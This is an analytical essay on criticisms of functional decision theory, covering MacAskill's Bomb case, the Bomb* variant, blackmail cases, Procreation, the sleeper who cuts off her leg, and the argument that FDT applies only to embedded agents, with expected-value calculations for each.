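MacAskill derives FDT's verdict without any arithmetic, and the arithmetic shows that it depends on his numbers. Let e be the predictor's error rate and D the agent's loss if she dies, in dollars. Assume that the simulation saw just what she sees, and that she would take Left if she found it empty. Her output on seeing the bomb then has these results:

| Output on seeing the bomb | Prediction | What she finds in Left | Probability | Loss |
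|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Correct | Nothing | 1 − e | $0 |
| Left | Mistaken | Bomb | e | D |
| Right | Correct | Bomb | 1 − e | $100 |
| Right | Mistaken | Nothing | e | $0 |

The output "Left" has an expected loss of e × D, and "Right" has an expected loss of $100 × (1 − e). An FDT agent therefore takes Left only if

e × D < $100 × (1 − e).

At an error rate of one in a trillion trillion, this holds as long as D is below about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual output. If D is $1,000,000, the output "Left" has an expected loss of a billionth of a billionth of a dollar. MacAskill is therefore right about what FDT recommends to anyone with remotely ordinary values, provided that the simulated agent saw the bomb.

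A less accurate predictor changes the answer. If D is $1,000,000, Left is better only if the error rate is below about 0.01%. The usual predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time. With that predictor, "Left" would have an expected loss of $10,000 and "Right" an expected loss of $99, so an FDT agent would pay the $100. She would take Left only if dying were less bad for her than losing $9,900.

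Doubts about the predictor have the same effect as a higher error rate. Suppose the agent thinks there is some chance that the predictor was a fraud who put a bomb in Left whatever he expected her to do. If D is $1,000,000 and she puts this chance above about one in ten thousand, FDT recommends Right. This is the probability she would have given to fraud before she saw the bomb, because an FDT agent also counts the cases in which she would not have seen one. Hardly anyone could be so sure of a stranger's honesty and powers. One reader of *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* comments that a person in this position has more likely been misinformed about the predictor, and should take Right. In real life, then, FDT would almost certainly recommend Right. But MacAskill can stipulate that she has no such doubts, and a theory of rational choice should give a sensible recommendation in that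 case too.

### Valuing life without limit

If D is infinite, e × D is infinite for any error rate e above zero, so an FDT agent takes Right. Most people might seem to value their lives this way, in which case FDT gives them the advice they want.

An agent with such values would have no basis for making everyday decisions. Every act, including crossing the street or staying at home, carries some risk of death, so every act would have an infinite expected loss. She could instead choose the act with the lowest chance of death and consider money only to break ties. This would let her take Right, but she would also have to give up everything she owned to avoid a one in a trillion trillion risk of death.

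People who are horrified by taking Left accept much larger risks for much less than $100 whenever they drive to a shop. If the boxes were closed and the odds were the same, they could hardly call it irrational to take Left and save the money. A critic with ordinary values therefore accepts the gamble itself and objects to taking Left only when the agent can see that it contains the bomb.

Another of MacAskill's readers suspects that the horror of the bomb distorts people's judgement. Most people would refuse to press a button that paid them $100 but had one chance in a trillion trillion of burning them to death, even though no predictor is involved. The reader proposes replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine. The break-even error rate then rises to about 9%, so with the ordinary 99% predictor, "Left" has the lower expected loss, at $10 compared with $99 for "Right". An FDT agent who sees the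 fine in the Left box still takes that box and loses $1,000, instead of paying $100 for the other.

This version is much less shocking, and it may well be a fairer test of intuition. The conflict with Guaranteed Payoffs remains, because the agent still chooses an outcome she knows is $900 worse.

### What the simulation saw

The calculation assumed that the simulated agent saw the bomb. MacAskill doesn't specify whether it did, and several of his readers noticed that FDT's recommendation depends on this.

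Suppose the simulation found the Left box empty. Taking it was free and safe, so the simulation took it, and the predictor would then normally put no bomb there. If the real agent finds a bomb anyway, the predictor has made an error that he makes only once in a trillion trillion predictions. Her response to the bomb doesn't affect his prediction, because he simulated only her response to an empty box. If she took Left on seeing the bomb, she would die instead of losing $100. FDT therefore recommends Right, as CDT and EDT do. The same is true if the simulation chose between two closed boxes without a note.

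If the simulation saw the bomb and the note, the prediction depends on her output in her actual situation, and the table applies. MacAskill must have this reading in mind, because he argues that if she chose Left, the simulation would have done so too, which is a safe inference only if both had the same information.

The predictor has to show the simulation a note announcing his prediction, but he runs the simulation to find out what to predict. He also could not make a habit of announcing his predictions truthfully, because an agent could decide to do the opposite of whatever he announced, making every prediction he announced to her wrong.

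A commenter on *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025) calculates that, for the predictor to keep his error rate with this contrary agent, the probability that he leaves a note times the probability that the note is true must be below one in a trillion trillion. A predictor who is that reliable with everyone can therefore almost never leave a true note.

The commenter also accuses MacAskill of working out FDT's advice for a problem without a note and then applying it to a problem with one. An agent may find no note, a note saying that the predictor predicted Left, or a note saying that he predicted Right. Since she can take either box in each case, she has eight possible policies rather than two. If, as the commenter assumes, notes are extremely rare and the predictor is equally likely to leave one whatever he predicts, the best policy is to take Left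 when there is no note and Right when a note says that he predicted Right.

This objection does claim that someone has misapplied FDT, and it is fair given MacAskill's wording. But the result depends on the conditions under which the predictor leaves a note. He might first work out how she would respond to the bomb and the note together, and leave both only if she would take Right. Then her response to the note determines whether she sees it, and FDT recommends Left again.

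### Bomb*

Elias Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) rewrites the story to remove these gaps and calls the new version Bomb*. The predictor is Omega, the name writers on LessWrong usually give to a nearly perfect predictor. Both boxes are now transparent, and there is no note. The agent can see a live bomb in Left. Right contains a glitter bomb, which will cover her living room and take her hours to clean up. Omega predicted what she would do in exactly this situation, where she sees a bomb in Left. If he predicted that she would take Right, he put the bomb in Left, and otherwise he left that box empty. His failure rate in this situation is one in a trillion trillion. As before, he is dead and she is alone in the universe.

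Because Omega predicts her response to seeing the bomb, FDT's advice no longer depends on a guess about what a simulation saw. Schmied doesn't mention a simulation, since he thinks the example doesn't need to specify Omega's method. The contrary agent is no longer a problem either. If she would take Left on seeing a bomb, Omega leaves Left empty, and her response to an empty box can't falsify a prediction about her response to a bomb.

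FDT recommends Left if e × D is less than (1 − e) times the cost of the cleaning, which is the earlier condition with the cost of the cleaning in place of the fee. Schmied accepts this result. He wants to present FDT as a theory about keeping commitments, but he doesn't think presenting it that way changes what the agent should do.

The wording of Omega's failure rate matters. Suppose everyone he had tested before would have taken Right on seeing a bomb. He could then have achieved a perfect record by putting a bomb in every Left box, without predicting anything. The agent could learn nothing from that record about how often he errs with people who would take Left, and only an error of that kind could kill her. Schmied gives a failure rate for this situation, presumably meaning it to hold for her whichever way she would choose.

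He compares Bomb* to the transparent Newcomb problem, but FDT's advice is harder to accept in Bomb*. In the Newcomb problem, an agent who leaves the visible $1,000 behind normally also sees a million dollars, which she has because she is disposed to leave the thousand. She gives up a small part of what her disposition brought her. An agent who takes Left in Bomb* sees a bomb that her disposition should have prevented, and she suffers the full harm of that disposition without having gained anything from it.

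### How the agent came to face the bomb

In a comment on MacAskill's critique, Demski proposes that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a definite way of putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's construction. He says we should then judge agents by how well they deal with the construction, including situations that the thought experiment doesn't describe.

For Bomb, the construction is the whole process of predicting an agent's choice and filling the box accordingly. If a trillion trillion agents who would take Left go through it, on average one burns to death and the others lose nothing. If the same number who would take Right go through it, nearly all of them pay $100, or about $10²⁶ in total, which is why the break-even value of a life in Bomb is so high. Demski compares MacAskill's objection to the complaint of a gambler who accepted a bet at odds of a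 trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and now finds that the bet doesn't look so rational.

Demski's rule allows Bomb, because MacAskill's story includes a good construction once it is clear what the simulation saw, and Schmied's is better. The rule does change how we score the agents. Demski acknowledges that evaluating the agent's choice from before the prediction alters the problem as MacAskill describes it, but he thinks this is legitimate because MacAskill also mentions the other possible outcomes. If MacAskill had mentioned only a box that kills the agent and a box that costs her $100, an FDT agent would take the second. CDT and EDT agents would regard that as the same problem as Bomb, but an FDT agent would regard it as a completely different one.

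The construction would fail if the predictor never made mistakes. An agent who would take Left could then never find a bomb there, so she could never be in the situation MacAskill describes. Demski welcomes such impossibilities because they mean the agent's way of deciding has ruled out a bad outcome. He cites MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), the conversation between Soares and an anonymous correspondent. The correspondent agrees that problems about predictors need a fuller description, but suspects that game theorists would get the right answer once they had one. On this view, FDT may be a way to clarify ambiguous games rather than a rival theory of choice.

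MacAskill's predictor makes mistakes, though very rarely, so an agent who would take Left could find herself looking at a bomb. A defender of functional decision theory therefore can't dismiss the case as impossible and has to say what she should do.

MacAskill doubts that it matters how well an agent does in possible worlds other than her own. He adds that CDT and EDT could also do well by that standard if their defenders could choose the worlds. Demski's rule resolves the second objection, because the construction determines which worlds count and how likely each one is. It doesn't resolve the first, since an agent can know exactly how she came to face the bomb and still wonder why she should care about the others who didn't face it.

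### Accepting the verdict

*A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* (2021) argues directly that Left is the correct choice. An agent who would take Left almost never meets the bomb, so she almost always keeps her life and her $100. The essay borrows from Vaniver's comment on the critique, which compares judging FDT by the one case in a trillion trillion in which it kills someone to calling the victims of a plane crash fools for having boarded.

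The comparison leaves out the feature of Bomb that critics care about, which is that the agent knows about the explosion in advance and can still avoid it for $100. The passengers learned that the plane would crash only after boarding, when they could no longer get off. Demski's gambler is also a poor match, because he has already lost his money when he starts to complain.

Vaniver's bet on a coin is closer to the Bomb case. The loser can still refuse to pay, but an agent who would refuse never gets the chance to win. Similarly, an agent who takes Right whenever she sees the bomb will nearly always see one. Vaniver objects that Guaranteed Payoffs prevents an agent from cooperating with herself across the possible outcomes of an uncertain event.

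Commenters on *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* disagree about whether the agent in Bomb can assume that the situation described is real. One thinks Bomb misleads people unfamiliar with FDT because they naturally make this assumption. For a follower of FDT or updateless decision theory, whether the situation is real may depend on what she would do in it. Another asks what a thought experiment could be about if its situation isn't real, and insists that whatever is happening to an agent is real by definition.

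The first commenter is right that the two sides read such problems differently. But in the rare case where the predictor has erred, the bomb is real, and FDT still gives the same advice.

### Other counterexamples to Guaranteed Payoffs

Defenders also argue that Guaranteed Payoffs is false, whatever one thinks of Bomb. Several of MacAskill's readers cite Parfit's hitchhiker. Once she reaches the city, she has no uncertainty left, so under the principle she should not pay the driver. The blogger Zvi is baffled that anyone who takes decision theory seriously could accept a principle with this result. In a comment on *Anyone want to debate publicly about FDT?*, an AI alignment researcher objects that the principle rules out a wide class of desirable behaviour.

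These cases show that Guaranteed Payoffs is not a neutral starting point. It also rules out one-boxing when the agent can see the million, so accepting it means rejecting FDT even without the Bomb case. The cases refute the principle only for people who think that paying the driver is itself rational, not merely the result of a useful disposition.

Bomb is still a challenge for people who haven't made up their minds, because many of them would pay the driver but not take Left, and they need a reason to treat the two cases differently. They might say that the hitchhiker is paying for a rescue that happened, while the agent in Bomb would die for a saving she never made. But the loser of Vaniver's bet also pays for a gain she never made, so the same reason would lead them to give up the bet. They might instead appeal to the size of the loss, but FDT already takes that into account, and at MacAskill's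 odds the loss is far too small for FDT to recommend Right.

### Straight and counterfactual predictors

The defender of FDT who proposed the pragmatic version in 2026 explains differently why Left seems so strange, by distinguishing two kinds of predictor. A straight predictor forecasts what the agent will do and doesn't visibly change her situation in response. The predictor in the ordinary Newcomb problem is straight, since he fills a closed box. A counterfactual predictor forecasts what she would do in a situation that may never arise. The driver in Parfit's hitchhiker is counterfactual, because he must work out whether the agent would pay in a city she may never reach.

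A straight predictor couldn't leave an informative note in Bomb. He would have to write the note before running the simulation, so that the simulated agent could read it, but he decides whether to plant the bomb only after he sees the result. The note would therefore be the same whether or not there was a bomb. If such a note were an agent's only evidence, taking Left would be an ordinary gamble with excellent odds. For the note to be informative, the predictor must be counterfactual. He predicts what the agent would do if she found the note and the bomb, and leaves both if she would take Right and neither if she would take Left.

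With a counterfactual predictor, Bomb resembles a ransomware attack. A criminal can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 to restore it. If the company refuses, it loses the data, but the criminal has wasted his effort and attracted police attention. He therefore attacks only if he predicts that the company will pay. This means he attacks companies run on CDT, which would pay, and leaves alone those run on FDT, which would refuse. Once in a trillion trillion times, he wrongly predicts that an FDT company will pay and attacks it. The company still refuses, and loses its data.

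The only thing the analogy adds to Bomb is a reason for the predictor to spare those who would take Left. It is meant to show that Bomb belongs to game theory as much as to decision theory, and that game theory is full of policies that benefit people overall but leave them worse off when they have to carry them out. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other rejects the split. Rejecting a small share costs the responder money, yet people known to reject small shares get better offers.

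This makes FDT's advice more familiar, but game theorists disagree about whether such policies are rational. Many require a strategy to prescribe the best available move at every point in a game, including points the player doesn't expect to reach. By that standard, the responder should accept any share above zero, and the agent in Bomb should take Right. Demski likewise treats Bomb as a single-player game in which FDT selects the strategy with the highest expected value, while CDT also requires each move to be the best one from that point on. Guaranteed Payoffs imposes much the same requirement when nothing is uncertain.

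The ransomware story may also seem more reasonable than Bomb because real companies have to think about future criminals. MacAskill removed that consideration by making his agent the last person in the universe. The analogy doesn't rely on it, and its proponent concedes that the word "rational" doesn't settle whether to judge an agent by her policy or by what it makes her do in the unlucky case.

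Only the replies about the simulation and the note would show that MacAskill misapplies FDT. They succeed if the simulation never saw the bomb, or if the predictor leaves notes regardless of how the agent would respond to them, but neither possibility arises in Bomb*. Demski, *A Defense of Functional Decision Theory* and the proponent of pragmatic FDT accept that FDT recommends Left and argue that this recommendation is correct. Some defenders argue that the agent does not know she will burn, because she may be the simulation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* argues this for Bomb, and *FDT only applies to embedded agents* argues it for Bomb*. These defenders also think she should take Left.

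## Blackmail, procreation and other costly verdicts

Critics of FDT have cases besides Bomb in which its advice looks self-destructive. An FDT agent may let a blackmailer ruin her rather than pay him a dollar, have children who will make her miserable, or cut off her own leg. Some of these verdicts follow from FDT's rule for choosing. Others rest on a doubtful assumption about what depends on the agent's decision function, or on a case that couldn't happen as described.

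### Mechanical blackmail

In a case that Yudkowsky and Soares call mechanical blackmail, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program to publish it, which would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once she starts the program, it sends the agent a letter, and the only way to stop it is for the agent to wire $1,000 within 24 hours. The blackmailer doesn't want to ruin herself, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay.

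CDT and EDT agents who receive the letter compare losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000, so they pay. The blackmailer can foresee this and safely threaten them. An FDT agent reasons that whether a letter comes depends on what she would do with it. If her output on receiving it is "pay", it comes and she loses $1,000. If her output is "refuse", she loses $1,000,000, but only if the blackmailer wrongly expects her to pay. She therefore refuses if

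chance of a mistaken threat × $1,000,000 < $1,000,

which means that the chance must be below 0.1%.

Yudkowsky and Soares calculate that refusing at 0.09% has an expected loss of $900, so she refuses. They add that she would pay at 0.011%, but this must be a misprint for 0.11%, because the expected loss from refusing would be only $110 at 0.011%, compared with $1,100 at 0.11%.

If 10,000 agents who would refuse face the 0.09% blackmailer, about nine of them receive a letter and lose $9 million in total, while 10,000 agents who would pay lose $10 million. The nine know that the blackmailer has misjudged them and that refusing will cost them a million dollars each, but under FDT they should still refuse. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this because they think it is advantageous to be the kind of agent who decides this way.

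The 0.1% threshold assumes that everyone who would pay gets a letter. If the blackmailer overlooked half of them, the expected cost of being a payer would fall to $500, and the threshold to 0.05%. More generally, FDT recommends refusing if

(chance of a threat if she would refuse) ÷ (chance of a threat if she would pay) < demand ÷ harm.

If a blackmailer threatens everybody, the left side equals 1, and an FDT agent pays any demand smaller than the harm, just as a CDT agent would.

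As with the transparent boxes, CDT and EDT agents would choose to bind themselves in advance. A causal decision theorist might conclude that an agent who can bind herself in time doesn't need FDT. Soares objects in a footnote to MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*, with a case called retrocausal blackmail. A researcher who has an AI system's original source code can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each. The system can stop the virus only by paying him $100 million, and he releases it only if he is confident that the system will pay. The system can rewrite itself after he obtains the code but before he decides, and he allows for this in his prediction.

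A CDT system has no reason to bind itself to refuse, because rewriting itself now can't affect the code the researcher already has. It therefore pays. By the ratio above, an FDT system refuses as long as the researcher attacks refusers less than two-thirds as often as payers. Soares admits that this argument wouldn't persuade a committed CDT agent, who has no objection to paying. He offers it to people still choosing between theories.

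### One dollar to avert ruin

In Schwarz's version, the agent can escape ruin by making a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting who will pay, but not infallible. The agent is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter anyone. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT she should refuse, because people who refuse seldom receive threats, but Schwarz can't see how that is relevant to someone who has already received one.

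If ruin would cost her $1,000,000, she should refuse under FDT only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. The table again uses the assumption that everyone who would pay receives a threat.

| Demand | Harm if she refuses | FDT refuses if the chance of a mistaken threat is below |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
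| $1 | $100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| $99,000 | $100,000 | 99 in 100 |

The last two rows use sums suggested by James, a reader of Schwarz's blog. He argued in 2022 that the example is compelling because we sensibly feel that one should pay a small demand to avert a large harm, and that FDT is consistent with this feeling. Schwarz agreed that FDT may recommend paying the dollar if the blackmailer is fallible enough. But he insisted that there could be a highly, though not perfectly, reliable blackmailer whom FDT recommends refusing to pay.

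Schwarz is right, but such a blackmailer would have to be extraordinary, and an agent would need to be almost certain that he doesn't just threaten everyone. *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, by the LessWrong writer Heighn, illustrates the problem with a more extreme version of the case. (Omnizoid is Bentham's Bulldog's username on LessWrong.) The demand is again $1, and there is one chance in a googol (10^100) that the blackmailer threatens someone who won't give in. FDT recommends refusing if he predicts each victim's response and errs that rarely, but paying if he threatens everyone and only one person in a googol holds out. Nearly everyone who receives a threat pays in both cases, so a long record of successful blackmail wouldn't show which kind of blackmailer he is.

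For real blackmailers, then, FDT would recommend paying the dollar. The objection still applies to an imagined agent who knows that her blackmailer is accurate enough, because FDT requires her to accept ruin rather than pay a dollar. This verdict follows from the theory's rule, as does its verdict in Bomb.

Schwarz thinks a better way to protect people from blackmail is to give them some pride. A proud man might prefer exposing his blackmailer to paying her, even if doing so ruined him, and a blackmailer who knew this would leave him alone. *Defending Functional Decision Theory*, also by Heighn, compares this to improving a bad chess program by declaring the opening position a win. Heighn adds that the remedy changes with the problem, since Schwarz made the prisoners in the twin dilemma care about each other, which wouldn't help against blackmail.

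Pride also doesn't adjust to how good the blackmailer's predictions are, though it may well explain how people resist blackmail in practice. To refuse a $1 demand on causal grounds, the man would have to value his defiance at more than $999,999. He would then also defy a blackmailer who threatened everybody regardless of what he predicted, whereas an FDT agent would pay.

### Predictors who never err

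Some defenders dismiss the blackmail case by saying that FDT agents never face it. Heighn argues this in *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"*, reasoning that a blackmailer would know that an FDT agent won't pay. A reader of Schwarz's blog had argued similarly in 2019 that anyone threatened by an infallible blackmailer can be certain that she won't follow FDT. Schwarz replied that the predictors in his cases can all make mistakes.

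Soares explains in *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* why the argument works for infallible predictors. Suppose someone says that an agent has received a letter from an infallible mechanical blackmailer. If the agent would pay, the description is consistent. If she would refuse, the description is contradictory, because the blackmailer would have foreseen her refusal and would not have sent the letter. Whether an agent can be in this situation therefore depends on how she decides.

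Soares thinks that all decisions work by making some descriptions inconsistent. When someone writes a program to do her taxes, the computer can't do anything else without contradicting the code. Likewise, an agent who follows a good decision procedure can't choose the worse option without contradicting the procedure. Soares writes that "forcing the contradiction never works, but it always would've worked". No agent ever finds herself in a contradictory situation, but a predictor may have to imagine her in one.

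A critic therefore can't use an infallible blackmailer to show that FDT ruins people. But this doesn't answer Schwarz's objection, because a blackmailer who can err may still send a letter to an agent who would refuse, and that agent then bears the loss.

How accurate the predictor must be also depends on the case. Soares remarks that the termite letter in XOR blackmail still works as an example if the predictor is right 99% of the time, or possibly even 51%. Paying never helps with the termites in that case, whereas in mechanical blackmail it stops the program. If the blackmailer is right 99% of the time about each kind of agent, the expected loss is $10,000 for refusing and $990 for paying, so an FDT agent pays.

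Defenders of CDT can also object to inconsistent scenarios. In Death in Damascus, a woman in Damascus learns that Death is coming for her tomorrow. Death predicts perfectly where people will be, and fleeing to Aleppo would cost her $1,000. An FDT agent accepts that Death will find her wherever she goes, so she stays and saves the money. A CDT agent treats Death's location as independent of her choice. Whenever she expects to be in one city, she expects Death to be there too and wants to go to the other.

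Soares's anonymous correspondent in the MIRI conversation suspects that the problem is at fault, because a CDT agent can't both predict her own choice correctly and make the best response to that prediction. Soares answers that this is true only if CDT defines the best response, since an FDT agent can expect to stay and then do so. If a problem's description is consistent for one kind of agent but not for another, the two sides still have to argue about whether that counts in the first agent's favor.

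### Procreation

In Schwarz's Procreation, which involves no predictor, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that they would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended not having children, he might well never have been born, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. Schwarz concludes that FDT tells him to have children. A CDT agent with the same father would stay childless and have a much better life.

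*Defending Functional Decision Theory* assumes that the man values a life with children at $100,000, a childless life at $1,000,000 and never existing at $0, and that his father's decision matches his own with 99% probability. An FDT agent then has children, because the output "have children" is worth 0.99 × $100,000 = $99,000 and "stay childless" is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000.

With these values, he has children only if the probability of a match is above about 91%. Schwarz says only that there is a significant probability that the man wouldn't exist, and this might be much lower than 91%. Schwarz could lower the threshold by making the misery milder. If a life with children were worth $900,000, a 53% probability of a match would be enough, but the advice to have children would be much less shocking.

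It is also doubtful that father and son computed the same function on the same inputs. The son's reason for having children is that his own existence depends on what FDT recommends. His father had the same reason only if the grandfather also followed FDT in the same situation, as James objects in a comment on Schwarz's blog. If the father's existence wasn't at stake, FDT would have recommended avoiding the misery by not having children, and the son would never have been born. Such a difference between father and son would change what FDT recommends, whereas the different colours of the twins' rooms did not affect their reasoning.

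The reader who commented in 2019 followed this chain back through the family. The first ancestor to use FDT didn't have a father who used it, so he had no reason to accept a miserable life. He would have stayed childless, and none of his descendants would have existed to face the problem.

Schwarz replies to James that the son only has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice, and may be wrong. This makes the story possible. The first ancestor to use FDT may have been misled by the same kind of evidence about his own father. He would then have had children on FDT's advice, and so would his son and grandson, whose beliefs about their fathers would be true. But unless the line has no beginning, its first member must have been misled. A man with such evidence should probably suspect that his father had children because he wanted them, not because he followed FDT.

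If the father computed the same function on the same inputs, the son's existence depends on that function's output. One of Heighn's readers doubts this because the father presumably never simulated his son, but he didn't need to, just as the twins don't need to simulate each other. Bentham's Bulldog argues in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that someone who already exists has no reason to give up the benefits of staying childless to make his existence more likely. This is an objection to FDT's rule, and it applies equally to leaving $1,000 behind when the million is already visible.

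The main objection in the published replies is that the comparison with CDT is unfair. Heighn points out that because the father follows FDT, an FDT son risks not existing if he chooses to stay childless, while a CDT son risks nothing. The two sons therefore face different problems. If the father followed CDT, an FDT son would stay childless and live happily, while a CDT son would probably never be born. Heighn proposes a fairer version, Procreation*, in which the father used the same procedure as the son. In that version, FDT agents live miserably and CDT agents almost certainly don't exist.

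Bentham's Bulldog responds that FDT agents could do better by following CDT. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #3*, answers that following CDT wasn't an option, since the son was choosing only whether to have children. Heighn is right that Procreation is a poor way to compare how well the two theories' followers live. But someone can think FDT's advice is bad without making that comparison. Procreation* doesn't make the advice any better, and it has the same problem with ancestors.

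Another reader of Schwarz's blog, who signs as D, has a simpler example, which Schwarz tidied up in his reply. On Monday Alice paid Fred $20 for walking her dog, and on Friday she asks for $9 back. She convinces him that before paying him she had worked out whether FDT would tell him to return the $9. She found that it would, which amused her so much that she paid him $20 instead of the $10 she would otherwise have paid. An FDT agent in Fred's place returns the $9, because he then ends up with $11 rather than $10. A CDT agent keeps the whole $20. Alice needn't know which theory Fred follows, because what she paid depended only on what FDT recommends.

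This case needs no doubtful assumptions about ancestors, and it supports a point that Schwarz wanted to make with Procreation. An FDT agent takes into account everything that depends on FDT's output, even if it would have happened just the same to someone who ignored FDT. Under FDT, Fred should still hand over the money, even if a defender can call the case unfair because Alice responds to a theory's advice rather than to what Fred would actually do.

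D also argues that an aeroplane flown by FDT would crash. Three identical autopilots vote on each movement of the controls, many times a second. When an FDT autopilot supposes that its function gives a different command now, it may also have to suppose that all three gave different commands in similar moments earlier in the flight, which contradicts its instrument readings. Schwarz sees no reason why the plane would crash. The version of FDT that compares policies avoids the difficulty, because a policy can prescribe a different command for each instrument reading. D's argument therefore relies on a poor model of what depends on the function.

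A similar case is harder for CDT. Schwarz imagines three human pilots who vote on whether to fly on or divert to the nearest airport. Each vote matters only if the other two pilots disagree, and their disagreement would suggest that something is wrong. Under CDT, it therefore seems that each pilot should vote to divert, even when everything is working. Schwarz admits this is perplexing at first glance.

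### The sleeper and the leg

In his exchange with Heighn, Bentham's Bulldog gave the example of a being who tends to create people who will cut off their own legs for no benefit. In Heighn's more exact version, the being predicts almost perfectly what people would do if they existed, and creates only those who would cut off their legs. These people would rather exist without legs than not exist, but would most like to exist with them. Heighn accepts that under FDT they should cut off their legs, because their decision procedure also runs in the being's head. In *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra*, Bentham's Bulldog answers that people only make decisions after they exist, when there is no chance that they won't exist.

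Bentham's Bulldog published a better version in 2026, in which the agent exists from the start. Everyone is in a deep sleep. A predictor simulates the agent to find out whether, thirty years after waking, she would painfully cut off her leg for no benefit. He wakes her if and only if he predicts that she would. His predictions are 99.9% accurate, and waking is very good for her. She has now been awake for thirty years.

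Suppose that waking is worth $1,000,000 to her and that cutting off her leg would be as bad as losing $200,000. The output "cut" has an expected value of 0.999 × $800,000 = $799,200, and the output "don't cut" has an expected value of 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $1,000. Under FDT, she should cut off her leg, and the same would be true if cutting it off were as bad as losing any amount up to about $999,000. Bentham's Bulldog finds this crazy, because she is already awake and cutting off her leg can't make that more likely.

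Doubts about the predictor matter less here than in the $1 blackmail. Suppose she thinks that nobody may have simulated her and that she would have woken anyway. With these values, under FDT, she should still cut off her leg if she is more than about 20% sure that the story is true. As in Bomb, this is her estimate before she takes into account what she now sees (here, that she is awake).

The verdict in this case comes from FDT's rule. A defender can't dismiss the case as inconsistent, because the predictor sometimes wakes people who would keep their legs. The predictor also simulates the agent, so the doubt about dependence in Procreation doesn't arise here.

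One reader suggested that Parfit's hitchhiker, once she has reached the city, would illustrate the same point more cleanly. Bentham's Bulldog replied that the hitchhiker had an earlier opportunity to act rationally, in the desert. The sleeper had no such opportunity, made no promise, and wouldn't repay anybody by cutting off her leg. Someone who would pay the driver out of gratitude or to keep her word can therefore consistently refuse to cut off her leg. But if she would pay because of what he predicted, she has to explain why the prediction in the sleeper's case doesn't give her the same reason to cut off her leg.

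## The argument that FDT applies only to embedded agents

In both Bomb* and the sleeper's case, the agent is sure that she is the real person and not the predictor's model of her. The 2026 LessWrong essay that limits FDT to embedded agents argues that nobody to whom FDT applies could be sure of this, so critics who rely on such cases are attacking a self-contradictory "unembedded FDT" instead of the real theory.

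### The steps of the argument

The essay starts from what a predicted agent can rationally believe. Its argument has six steps:

1. FDT is a theory for an agent who rationally believes that someone else can predict her actions.
2. This belief is rational only if she knows of some causal connection between her actions and the predictions.
3. The prediction comes before the action, so the action can't cause it. Something else, which the author calls the agent's code, must cause both.
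4. The predictor must be able to know this code, so it is part of the predictor's world, which is also the agent's world. The agent is therefore embedded.
5. An embedded agent can't know that her world isn't a simulation. To know that nothing lies outside it, she would have to be bigger than it.
6. So if a thought experiment includes a predicted agent who knows that she isn't in a simulation, it describes an agent who couldn't exist, and FDT's advice to her is no objection to the theory.

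Someone could accept that FDT's agents are all embedded and still think that these agents can know they are real, so the conclusion about embeddedness doesn't establish the one about simulations.

The author doesn't think people should always be agnostic about whether they are in a simulation. Dreams are usually imperfect enough for us to notice that something is off, and nobody is known to have woken from a fifty-year illusion, so it is not absurd to be 99% confident that one is not in a simulation. But someone whose actions Omega can predict almost perfectly should think it more likely that she is in one of his simulations.

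The essay, a reply to Schmied, applies this reasoning to Bomb*. The agent sees a live bomb that Omega would almost certainly not have put there if she were going to take Left. The story rules out the explanations that would occur to her in real life, such as that Omega is a fraud or wants to murder her. The author concludes that the agent must be in a counterfactual simulation, perhaps a hallucination that Omega has induced to see what she would do. She should therefore take Left, which may even cause the real Left box to be empty.

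### What a predicted agent has to believe

As the twin dilemma showed, the opening claim doesn't work as a definition of FDT. It also doesn't distinguish FDT from CDT, since a CDT agent in Newcomb's problem believes that someone has predicted her choice. One of the essay's readers points out that the description would fit EDT too, although EDT and FDT disagree about whether to pay up after losing a bet like Vaniver's. These objections don't refute the argument, which only requires that the disputed cases involve an agent who rationally believes that someone can predict her.

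The demand for a causal connection is reasonable if it isn't taken too strictly. Someone who has watched Omega make a thousand correct forecasts can infer that they weren't lucky guesses without knowing how he makes them. The author says in a footnote that the connection is meant to explain why Omega can predict her, not how she decides.

*A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* describes a predictor who forecasts an agent's choice from her nationality. The case fits the argument because her upbringing influences both her choice and his forecast, but it is less reasonable to call this common cause her code. She is embedded, and she rationally believes that someone can predict her. Yet if she is sure that the predictor uses only her nationality, FDT and CDT both recommend taking two boxes. Being embedded and predicted is therefore not enough to make the two theories disagree.

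Reliable agreement doesn't always need a common cause either, as the calculators built by humans and aliens illustrate. A mathematician in a distant galaxy might work out what a function outputs without knowing that anyone uses it to make decisions. If it is an agent's decision function, his answer depends on it in the sense FDT requires, even though the agent's code had no influence on him. The agent would need evidence that he exists before she could rationally take him into account. But that evidence has to reach her from him, while the argument requires him to have access to her code.

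An agent who can read her own program might be able to recognise this sort of dependence, but it is less clear how people could. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* lists this among the field's unsolved problems, because humans can't treat their own decisions and those of others as well-defined mathematical problems.

### Prediction through a narrow channel

One reader objected to the step from prediction to embeddedness, pointing out that a statistical model with only about a hundred parameters can predict a person's choices in rock paper scissors after observing some of her moves. The model doesn't need to contain her or have access to her code. Even if an agent stood outside the universe and communicated with it through a narrow channel, something inside could predict her choices from what she had already sent. She would then have to consider how her choice related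 to that prediction.

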